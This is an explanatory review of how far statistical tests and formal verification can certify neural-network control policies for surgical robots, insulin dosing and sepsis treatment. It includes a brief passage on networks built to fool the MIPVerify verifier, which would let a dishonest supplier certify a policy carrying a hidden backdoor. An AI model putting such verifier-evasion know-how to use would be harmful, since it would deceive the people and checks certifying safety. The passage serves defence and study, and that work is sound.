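The confidence level, 1 − δ, describes the test used to calculate ε, the bound on the policy's failure rate. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh runs, the calculated bound would be true in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, ask developers to specify ε and 1 − δ separately because more testing reduces only the uncertainty about the failure rate. A patient's reaction to a drug can remain unpredictable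 even after a million runs.

### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a policy that fails with probability ε or more, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the chance of passing such a policy at or below δ, an evaluator therefore needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

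Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. For any small bound ε on the failure rate, the number of runs needed at 95% confidence is about 3/ε.

| Failure bound | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% | Runs at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
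| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many runs, while lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. If a simulated operation takes one minute, three million of them take almost six years on one computer, or about two days on a thousand. Even 2,995 operations on patients would make a very large trial.

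An evaluator who allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs to establish the 0.1% bound, and has to choose this plan in advance. Suppose the evaluator plans for 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,740. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 runs or one in 4,740. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and more extensions would raise it further.

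Hoeffding's inequality is instead used to estimate a failure rate, whatever its value. After n runs, the chance that the observed rate differs from the true rate by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Estimating a rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, compared with 299 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. The inequality has to hold even for rates near 50%, where results vary most, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Using it to establish the 0.1% bound would take about 1.5 million runs without a failure.

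Passing a test at 95% confidence does not make a policy 95% likely to be safe. Suppose a team tests 1,000 policies, of which 10 fail once in 10,000 runs and 990 fail slightly more than once in 1,000. About seven of the first group will complete 2,995 runs without a failure, but so will about 50 of the second. Nearly nine in ten of the policies that pass therefore exceed the bound of one failure in 1,000 runs, even though the test worked as specified.

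To calculate the probability that a particular policy is safe, the evaluator also needs a prior, a judgement made before the test of how likely each failure rate is. Belzner and Wirsing start from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and update it after every run. Testing stops when the probability that the policy meets the requirement, or the probability that it doesn't, is high enough. If no run fails, it takes 2,994 runs to reach a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%, almost the same number as under the zero-failure rule.

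But the procedure as written would reject every policy after the first run. A uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.1% that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and one successful run raises this to 0.2%. That leaves a 99.8% probability that the policy is unsafe, which is enough for rejection. The procedure works for looser requirements, but a requirement this strict needs a different prior or a minimum number of runs before rejection.

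### What the runs have to be like

The zero-failure rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they come from the operating distribution, and that the policy stays fixed throughout.

Repeated tests on a few anatomies can badly violate the assumption of independence. Suppose a team builds 30 simulated patients and runs the policy 100 times on each, without a failure. If the outcome depends mainly on anatomy, the other 99 runs on each patient add almost no information. The team effectively has 30 independent cases, and 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below 9.5% at 95% confidence. Treating all 3,000 runs as independent would incorrectly lower that bound to 0.1%.

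The operating distribution matters because the bound applies to the average failure rate over it. An average of 0.1% is compatible with a rate of 10% among the 1% of patients who have an unusual spine. If the policy is later used at a hospital where a fifth of the patients have such a spine, its overall failure rate will be at least 2%, even though the original test was correct.

A policy can choose its actions partly at random and still count as fixed, as long as the rule for choosing them doesn't change. If the policy keeps learning during the test, the early runs are evidence about earlier versions of it.

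### Choosing among tested policies

Suppose a team trains 300 policies, all of which fail slightly more than once in 1,000 runs, and gives each of them the 2,995-run test. Each policy has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the team should expect up to 15 false passes. If the team then publishes one that passed as having a failure rate "below 0.1% at 95% confidence", the claim will be false even though the arithmetic is correct.

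The team can correct for this with the union bound by testing each policy at an error level of 0.05/300. The chance of even one false pass is then at most 5%. This raises the requirement to 8,696 runs without a failure for each policy, or about 2.6 million runs for all 300.

Choosing one policy by any method and then testing it on 2,995 fresh runs takes much less testing. But the stated confidence level holds only for the first policy tested this way. If that policy fails and the team tests another, it is again selecting among policies. After 20 unsafe candidates in a row, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. Retraining the policy after every failure and restarting the count creates the same problem, because each retrained policy is a new candidate. One remedy is to divide the error level in advance, with 2.5% for the first candidate, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that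 the total never exceeds 5%.

Most policies that wrongly pass the zero-failure test have failure rates only slightly above the bound. A policy that fails in 0.3% of runs has about a 0.01% chance of passing the 2,995-run test, so even among 300 such policies, a pass is unlikely. Selection makes the stated confidence level wrong, but it is unlikely to result in passing a policy that fails many times as often as the bound allows.

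Choosing among many policies does not weaken an exhaustive proof, like those for the three colonoscopy policies chosen out of 300. A correct verifier never passes a policy that violates the written property, whereas a test at 95% confidence can do so up to 5% of the time. But if the written property has a gap, a search through many policies may find one that passes because of the gap.

### Boundaries fitted to the sample

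The zero-failure rule tests whether a policy is safe on average. Prashant and Easwaran also try to identify the states from which it is safe, using a scenario method that fits this set of states to a sample of runs.

The method runs a trained policy 1,000 times and labels each run as safe or unsafe. It then fits two linear barrier functions, one marking a strict safe region and the other a more lenient region around it. Both functions work on a compressed description of the state, which a second neural network learns from images. The safety of states between the two boundaries is uncertain, so the next phase of training concentrates on them, and the method then recalculates the bounds.

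Fitting a boundary uses up some of the evidence, because a flexible boundary can bend around the particular failures in the sample. Their method relies on a theorem from control engineering that accounts for this. If the N sampled runs contain no violations and the boundary has d adjustable numbers, the theorem requires

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With d = 1, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which is the zero-failure rule. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the values used in the study, the failure bound is 0.69% for one adjustable number, 0.92% for two and more than 2% for ten.

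Prashant and Easwaran calculate their published bounds with a simpler formula, which they present as a consequence of the theorem. With no violations, it becomes

ε = (d − 1 + √(2(d − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N.

This cannot be right for d = 1, because it gives a failure probability of zero after a single successful run. For d = 2 it gives 0.47% instead of 0.92%, and the theorem supports only about 95% confidence in the 0.47% figure, not 99.9%. How much this affects the reported bounds depends on how many violations and adjustable numbers were used to calculate them.

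The bounds are loose. For a simulated four-legged robot, the upper bound on the probability of a violation fell from 41% to 18% after the second phase of training. For a pole balanced on a cart, it fell from 48% to 15%. A policy can therefore be "probably approximately safe" at 99.9% confidence even though its probability of a violation could be as high as 15%. The bounds also depend on the assumption that the training runs are representative of deployment.

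### Better treatment from old records

Nobody could responsibly try out an untested insulin policy on patients until enough days had passed without harm. High-confidence policy improvement uses data that doctors or patients have already collected under an existing policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set the requirement

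Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns. The function g is the expected harm under that policy minus the expected harm under the existing one, and the user chooses how to measure harm. If the evidence for a new policy is too weak, the algorithm can return the existing one, for which g is zero. The confidence level describes the algorithm. At δ = 0.05, at most one dataset in 20 should lead it to return a policy with more expected harm than the existing one.

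One example is a person with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin before meals. The policy sets the dose, each day counts as one outcome, and the measure of harm is how much of the day the person has dangerously low blood sugar. In 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism, the algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found better policies with three to six months of data. A standard learning algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it.

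If 200 trials produce no harmful change, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that such changes occur less than 1.5% of the time in this simulation, well within a 5% allowance. But the guarantee is relative to the existing policy. If the old doses cause dangerous lows every week, a new policy that causes them just as often satisfies the requirement.

The harder step is to estimate how a policy would perform without trying it. A common technique is importance weighting. If the old policy gave a certain dose on 20% of occasions and the new one would give it on 60%, each recorded occasion with that dose counts three times. Over a day with three such doses, the weights multiply to 27. A few days that match the new policy can then dominate the estimate, and the technique cannot evaluate a dose that the old policy never gave.

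The statistical test has its own assumptions. Thomas and colleagues mention both Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality for turning the data into a bound. The t-test assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for rare events. If severe low blood sugar occurs on one day in 1,000, there is a 91% chance that 90 days of records contain no such day. The data would then show no variation, and the t-test's margin of error would be zero. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that mistake, but with 90 days of data its margin is about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use for a rare event. Both methods also assume that the days are independent, but an illness can disturb blood sugar for a week.

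*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) extends certification from records to sepsis, where a patient can deteriorate between two checks. Its policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check. The policy must keep the patient within a safety limit for the whole period with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The method tightens the safety limit at each check to allow for what may happen before the next one. The limit in the study is 8.5 mmol/L of blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. If lactate could rise by up to 1.5 mmol/L before the next check, the policy has to keep it at or below 7.0 mmol/L now. In each interval, the patient may already be above the tightened limit, or an unusually large disturbance may exceed the margin. The method allows each of these failures a probability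 of up to ε. Over at most K intervals, the union bound limits the total probability of failure to at most 2Kε. To keep this within α, ε must be no more than α/(2K), which is 0.31% for eight intervals and α = 5%.

For the same stated α, the size of the margin depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about disturbances. If only their average squared size is known, the margin has to cover disturbances up to 18 times their typical (root-mean-square) size. If large disturbances are as rare as in a normal distribution, covering those up to about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean is enough.

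Wang and colleagues prove that a policy learned from enough logged treatments will satisfy the requirement with high probability. The proof assumes that the importance weights are accurate and that the records cover the situations the new policy would create. A practical version estimates the margin from records too, using the change in the patient's state between checks. This estimate can miss the danger the method is meant to control. For example, if lactate rises by 2 and falls back before the next check, the recorded change is close to zero.

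The experiments do not test the full process of deriving a guarantee from patient records. The group trained its policies in a simulator, a neural network fitted to intensive-care records that represents one typical patient. It also replaced the estimated margin with a constant because the variable margin made training unstable. The best policy was safe in all 500 evaluation runs, while the same training algorithm with evenly spaced checks produced a policy that was safe in only 0.6% of runs. With 500 safe runs, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the best policy's failure rate for this one simulated patient, at 95% confidence.

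The evaluation also defines "safe" loosely. It counts violations only after a critical time, 20 hours in the main comparison, whereas the theorem covers the whole period. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that lactate above 2 mmol/L is abnormal and that levels above 4 mmol/L are associated with significantly higher mortality, but average lactate was 6.23 mmol/L under the policy with the perfect safety score.

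### Bounds that depend on an unknown constant

Some treatment settings have to be tested on the patient. A doctor adjusting a brain stimulator, for example, tries one setting after another, and each has to be safe the first time it is tried. SafeOpt, a widely used family of algorithms, handles this problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Researchers have used the approach for deep brain stimulation and for tuning robots.

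Let μ be the predicted result at a setting and σ the uncertainty of the prediction. The algorithm calculates a lower limit

μ − βσ

and tries only settings that this limit, together with a cap on how fast results can change between settings, shows to be above a safety threshold. The factor β has to be large enough for the limits to hold at all settings and all times at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Its formula includes an upper bound B on the norm of the unknown function. The norm is a single number that is larger for functions with more abrupt changes.

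The confidence level therefore covers measurement noise but not a wrong value of B. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with a known norm. They used δ = 0.01, so at most about 100 runs should have included an unsafe choice. None did when SafeOpt used the true norm, but 1,338 did when it used a norm of 2.5, which was too low. When they set β to 2, a common shortcut that skips the formula, 2,862 runs were unsafe.

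As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation had used some such shortcut and so had lost its theoretical guarantee. The formula is now easy to calculate, but it requires a bound on the norm, which is hard to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into a number. Guessing a very high bound doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm may then find no new setting it can classify as safe, and it is hard to tell what counts as high. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice while they depend on this bound.

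Their alternative, LoSBO, uses a limit L on how fast the result can change between settings and a limit E on the measurement error. Suppose a patient's comfort must stay above 5 on a ten-point scale. At the current setting it measures 7, accurate to within 0.5 (E), and it changes by at most 3 points per milliamp (L). True comfort is then at least 6.5, so any setting within 0.5 milliamps is safe. The guarantee is deterministic, so it has no δ. But if comfort can actually change by 6 points per milliamp, a step of 0.5 milliamps could lower it to 3.5.

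The main argument for this method is that engineers can often derive a maximum rate of change from physics, but a doctor may have no such source for an individual brain. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that neither limit is known in practice and that the rate of change is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Like *PACSBO* (2024), it proposes estimating the norm from data as the algorithm runs, and it offers a proof of safety for the resulting method. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating a rate of change requires measurements, the first of which must already be safe. The same difficulty seems to apply to estimating the norm. A known set of safe settings provides some data, but a function can be smooth there and drop sharply just outside.

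### When the argument itself is wrong

The confidence level doesn't include the chance that the runs were dependent, the simulator was wrong or the constant was too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed a way to include such possibilities while studying very unlikely catastrophes. Let X be the harmful event and A the statement that the safety argument is sound, including its assumptions. The analysis gives only P(X | A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The total is

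P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The second term sets a minimum for the total risk. If the assumptions have a 5% chance of failing, and harm has a 10% chance of occurring when they do, the total risk is at least 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, even if a perfect proof makes P(X | A) zero.

The formula can also be used to compare ways of lowering the total, which is at most 0.595% in this example with a failure bound of 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs instead of three thousand and reduce the total only to 0.5%. Keeping the 0.1% bound and halving the chance that the assumptions fail would reduce the total to 0.35% with no extra runs.

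According to Ord and colleagues, an argument is sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. They give evidence that errors are common in all three. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. The simplified formula in the scenario study is a similar error, and it reduces a stated confidence of 99.9% to about 95%.

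Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but their example of a flawed safety argument comes from an earlier collider at Brookhaven in the United States. A safety analysis of that collider put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers found and repaired a serious gap in the reasoning. The corrected estimate was even lower. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why P(X | not A) is usually well below 1.

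The 5% and the 10% are guesses, because nobody has counted how often the assumptions behind verified surgical policies fail, and their product is a guess too. With 1% and 2%, the minimum risk would be 0.02%. With 20% and 50%, it would be 10%. A hospital could not base an approval on a range that spans a factor of 500.

Ord and colleagues reply that crude estimates are enough to change how we interpret a very small calculated risk. Even the lowest figure in that range is 200 times a failure bound of one in a million. Leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it sets the term to zero, the least plausible guess of all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, adds that experts' rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials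 to rely on.

The reply justifies using the formula to judge a guarantee, but not reporting its result as the risk to a patient. The formula shows that a bound of one in a million means little if the assumptions have even a modest chance of failing. A surgeon cannot use it to determine whether the risk is 0.02% or 10%, and only evidence about the assumptions can narrow that range.

Extra uncertainty could raise or lower the risk of a treatment whose calculated risk is 30%. But a calculated risk of one in a million is so close to zero that nearly any plausible value of P(X | not A) is higher, so extra uncertainty almost always raises the risk.

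A second, independent argument can reduce the problem, because both would have to fail. If each has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 0.25%, and the minimum risk in the example falls from 0.5% to 0.025%. A closed-loop proof and three million simulated runs are not independent if both use the same model of how fat stretches, because a mistake in that model invalidates both.

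## Is the policy that was verified the policy that runs?

The policy that runs can differ from the one that was verified. A verifier reads a file of the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and usually treats the network as a formula in exact arithmetic. The robot runs a compiled program that rounds its results, takes its inputs from other software and passes its scores to code that picks the action. Any of these steps can differ from what the proof assumed, and a later update can change them. The verifier is also a program, so a bug in it can make its result wrong even for the formula it checked.

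### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Unsoundness is hard to notice because a false proof looks like a true one until someone finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for it using 26 small networks trained to have a total of 206 known counterexamples that strong automated searches could not find. A verifier that reports a proof in any of these cases must contain a bug.

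| Verifier | Cases it could process | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 10 or 7, depending on how it splits the problem |
| NeuralSAT | 206 | 10 or 4, depending on how it splits the problem |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

PyRAT avoided false proofs but found none of the counterexamples either, so it gave no answer in all 186 cases.

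The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools use a library that calculates ranges for average pooling, an operation that replaces each patch of an image with its average. The library gave wrong ranges, without any warning, when the patches did not lie exactly side by side. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Checking one tool's false proof with the other would not have exposed the error, because both tools gave the same wrong result. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

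The retraction policy takes only eight numbers as input, so it probably resembles the simplest networks in the benchmark, for which none of the tested tools gave a false proof. But the benchmark study did not test ProVe, which works like the retraction study's verifier, or VeriNet, which checked the colonoscopy policies.

Researchers also compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists errors for eight of the 13 tools in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one error in 3,165 answers. NeuralSAT made 94 in 2,731 (3.4%), and nnenum made 58 in 1,436 (4.0%). Agate, an early prototype, made 955 of the 1,135 errors. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which also have only a few inputs, ten of the 13 tools made no errors.

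These counts are not rates of false proofs, because they include claims of a violation made without a valid counterexample. Such claims are less dangerous, since they would not lead anyone to approve an unsafe policy. The counts can also miss false proofs. The organisers don't know the right answer in most cases and reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no tool can refute earns full points.

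A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too by recording how it reached them. For the toy network that chooses between "left" and "stay", the record would list the boxes and the score ranges in each. A second program then confirms that the boxes cover the whole region and that the ranges are correct. This program can be short enough for people to inspect line by line, because it doesn't need the complicated code for deciding where to split or for distributing the work over a graphics processor.

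Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition. The proofs take extra computation and storage, since one that splits a region into two million boxes must record every box. According to Zhou and colleagues, the existing method also works with only one verifier. A checker would have caught the pooling bug only if it had its own correct definition of pooling.

### Rounding and the order of operations

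Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits, "left" scores 0.11, and the score of "stay" is

6.54 + 3.48 − 9.90 = 0.12.

"Stay" should win. But if the chip starts by adding the first two numbers, it gets 10.02, rounds this to 10.0, and ends with 0.10, so "left" wins. If it starts with 6.54 − 9.90 = −3.36 and then adds 3.48, it gets 0.12, so "stay" wins. The order matters only because the scores are close. If "left" scored 0.05, "stay" would win either way.

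Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors are usually tiny. Bfloat16, a shorter format used on some AI chips, keeps only two or three. Software libraries also order operations for speed, and that order can differ between processors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a running network contradict a verifier's result. They used MIPVerify, which is designed to produce either a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. It had reported that certain small changes to an image could not alter how a network classified it. Jia and Rinard ran the same networks in PyTorch, a widely used software library, using two methods on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a change covered by the proof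 that did alter the classification. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard searched for images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the 26% is not an error rate for ordinary use. In their hardest successful case, the search had to overcome a score lead of only 0.00032.

The errors can be much larger if the network's designer wants to deceive the verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed 8,500 networks for this purpose, and the verifier MIPVerify gave a false proof for every one with each of three underlying solvers. When they disguised the networks to look more normal, MIPVerify still failed for all of them at every setting but the least effective, where it failed for at least 92%. A dishonest supplier could use such a network to get a policy certified with a backdoor,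 a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this, because trained networks normally tolerate small changes to their weights. For a policy from an honest developer, rounding probably matters only in narrow regions of the input space where two moves score almost the same.

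The competition's organisers have to deal with these strips when they judge counterexamples. They run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no verdict on such borderline cases holds for every way of running the network.

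### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to prove a larger gap between the scores. If rounding on the device changes each score by at most e, it is enough to prove

yⱼ − yᵢ > 2e,

where yᵢ is the exact score of the dangerous move and yⱼ that of the other. In the three-digit example, the error was 0.02 and the gap only 0.01, so the proof would correctly fail.

The difficulty is to find a reliable value for e. For a sum of n numbers in any order, a standard bound is

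error ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. With three digits, u is 0.005 and the bound is about 0.2, ten times the actual error. In single precision, u is about 0.00000006, so the bound for 1,000 numbers whose sizes add up to 100 is 0.006. Later layers can magnify the error, and the verifier has to follow it through each of them. The resulting ranges are wider, which means more splitting and more inconclusive results. Jia and Rinard warn against skipping this work and simply adding a small safety margin by guesswork, because nothing guarantees that the guess is large enough.

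The verifier also makes rounding errors. It can allow for them by directed rounding, which rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. This makes the proof valid for the exact formula but not necessarily for the device. In the example, a verifier that subtracts first gets 0.12 without rounding and correctly proves that "stay" wins in exact arithmetic, but a chip that adds first still chooses "left".

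The proof therefore has to cover the calculation that the device performs. Engineers can compile the policy once, fix the order and precision of its operations, and verify that version. This gives tighter bounds than allowing for every order, but the proof is valid only for that compiled program on hardware that rounds the same way. Some fast methods change more of the arithmetic than the order of a sum, and these need their own analysis. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. A policy with eight inputs probably doesn't need the fastest method, so a plain program with a fixed order may be good enough.

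Another remedy is to use whole numbers. If the chip counts in hundredths, the sum becomes 654 + 348 − 990 = 12 in every order, as long as the numbers fit in its memory. Networks that use a limited set of values are called quantised. Quantising a network changes it, so the proof has to be about the quantised version, and coarse values can make the policy perform worse. Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

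### Software between the camera and the network

The colonoscopy proofs start from sixteen brightness values, but a camera produces many thousands of pixels. Other software adjusts the exposure, reduces noise, crops the image and averages it into those sixteen values. An error in that software can affect far more decisions than rounding does.

Suppose the four squares at the top have a brightness of 0.82. The verified property forbids turning up at a brightness of 0.8 or more, so it applies here. A new version of the camera software then makes the picture 5% darker, while the network and the colon stay the same. The network now receives 0.78, so the property no longer applies and the policy may turn towards the wall.

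Some image processing is easy to include in the proof. If every pixel in a square has a brightness between 0.8 and 1, their average does too. The sixteen squares share no pixels, so their averages can vary independently. The existing proof therefore covers all images whose pixels lie in the corresponding ranges. Automatic exposure is harder to include because it makes each pixel's value depend on the whole image.

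Camera movement is harder still. One of the competition's benchmarks requires tools to prove that a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm along one axis or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The simulated endoscope travels 0.01 mm in about three milliseconds.

### Policies that choose at random

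A proof that the dangerous move never has the highest score is enough only if the device always makes the highest-scoring move. Many policies instead draw a move at random, which helps them explore during training. The usual rule gives move i the probability

P(i) = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + … + e^(yₖ)),

where k is the number of moves. If "stay" scores 2, "left" scores 1 and these are the only moves, the probability of "left" is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The policy satisfies the property and still moves left in more than a quarter of such situations. The retraction policy may have this problem, since it selects its moves partly at random.

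A verifier can also handle a policy that samples its moves from a softmax, by proving a gap between their scores. If the dangerous move always scores at least m below some other move, its probability is at most 1/(1 + eᵐ), whatever the remaining moves score. Limiting that probability to 0.1% per decision requires a gap of 6.9. Keeping the risk within 0.1% over 200 steps requires a gap of 12.2, because the union bound then allows only five in a million per decision. This check is barely harder than the original, but fewer policies will pass it. Training algorithms often reward some randomness, which works against such large gaps.

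Developers can also switch off the random choice after training. The original proof then applies, but they have to repeat any tests they ran with random choice, because the policy may now behave differently, for example by getting stuck where a random move used to free it. Alternatively, they can keep the random choice but remove forbidden moves before the draw.

A closed-loop proof has to follow every move that the policy might make. If the policy can choose any of seven moves at each step, there are 7⁷, or 823,543, possible sequences over seven steps from each starting position. There is only one if the policy always makes the top-scoring move and nothing else is random. Many sequences lead to the same position, so a program can merge them, but the work still grows quickly. The probabilities also differ between positions, so the verifier can give each move a range of probabilities within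 a box and calculate the worst case, as with the interval models for sepsis.

### Changes after the proof

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new policy performs better in every test. A policy that keeps learning during use would need a new proof after each update.

An update can affect whether the proof still applies, even if the weights stay the same. A new graphics driver may add numbers in a different order, and a new camera may come with different image processing. A device can compare a digital fingerprint of its policy file with that of the verified file, but this detects only changes to the file, so the developer also has to record the versions of the compiler, libraries, chip and image software that the proof assumes.

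A small change to the policy doesn't always require a full new proof. In the toy example, "stay" outscores "left" by at least 0.6 wherever the rib is within 1 mm. If an update changes each score by at most 0.2 in that region, "stay" still outscores "left" by at least 0.2. But someone has to prove the 0.2 limit, because comparing the two versions on sample inputs could miss a larger change.

Running the verifier again may take only hours for a small network, but a failure creates more work because developers have to train and verify another policy. If retrained policies passed as rarely as the constrained colonoscopy policies did (three in 300), developers would need about 100 attempts on average for each update. Starting from a policy that has already passed might improve the odds.

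Statistical tests on the finished device avoid several of these problems because every run includes the chip's rounding, the camera software and the random choice of moves. But to get thousands of runs, evaluators usually simulate operations on other computers, whose arithmetic and image processing may differ from the robot's. The results also apply only to the version tested, so every update requires a new set of runs.

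## What separates a policy verified in simulation from safe use on patients?

A proof or test in simulation covers only simulated patients. Real patients can respond in ways the simulator doesn't model, treatment can come later than the policy accounts for, and doctors can change the dose. Better simulation can close some of these gaps and laboratory tests others, but some require a trial on people.

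Insulin dosing is the clearest example, because researchers have spent almost two decades comparing its main simulator with real patients and correcting it.

### A simulator that replaced animal tests

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much insulin can lower glucose enough to make a patient unconscious within hours. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump through a control program designed to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L.

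The universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test insulin-dosing programs. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a population of virtual patients linked to models of the sensor and the pump. The sensor model reproduces calibration errors, noise and the delay before a change in blood glucose appears under the skin. The pump model includes the time insulin takes to reach the blood.

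Each virtual patient is a set of differential equations. The central one tracks Gₚ, the amount of glucose in the blood plasma:

dGₚ/dt = EGP + Ra − Uᵢᵢ − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ.

EGP is the glucose the liver releases, and Ra is the glucose that arrives from the gut after a meal. The brain and red blood cells use Uᵢᵢ, and the kidneys remove E. The last two terms describe glucose exchange with other tissues, which hold the amount Gₜ. Insulin lowers blood glucose by making these tissues use more of it and the liver release less. The model has 26 free parameters, such as the liver's sensitivity to insulin, and their values differ between virtual patients. The original population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

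In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas programs. In April, it allowed a human trial of one such program based solely on simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulated population represents the differences between people better than a few animals can. Simulation is also much faster, with 24 hours of treatment taking less than two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology* (2012). At that speed, the 2,995 patient-days that the zero-failure rule requires for a bound of 0.1% take about 100 minutes.

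The FDA's acceptance of the simulator was narrow. According to Kovatchev (2019), it covered approximating how people use glucose and insulin, how the sensor performs and how the pump delivers insulin. The 2009 paper calls simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) overlook this in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, where they write that the United States approved the simulator as a replacement for clinical trials. Animal tests help a regulator decide whether researchers may try a treatment on a few people under supervision. The simulator's acceptance didn't cover the separate decision of whether doctors should then use the treatment routinely.

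### What the virtual patients left out

The simulator's developers built its virtual patients with diabetes from data on healthy people. Visentin's doctoral thesis reports that researchers fitted the underlying model to data from 204 healthy subjects. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that reliable data on how the parameters vary between people existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers kept that variation and shifted the averages, for example by assuming that the liver releases more glucose in type 1 diabetes. They derived the virtual children from the virtual adults in a similar way.

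*One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) reports that the simulated population resembled the patients in a clinical trial, but nobody had yet fitted the model to data from people with type 1 diabetes. The paper proposes a method to do this and applies it to 47 patients. Fitting individuals is a stricter test because a population can have the right averages even if no virtual patient in it behaves like a real one.

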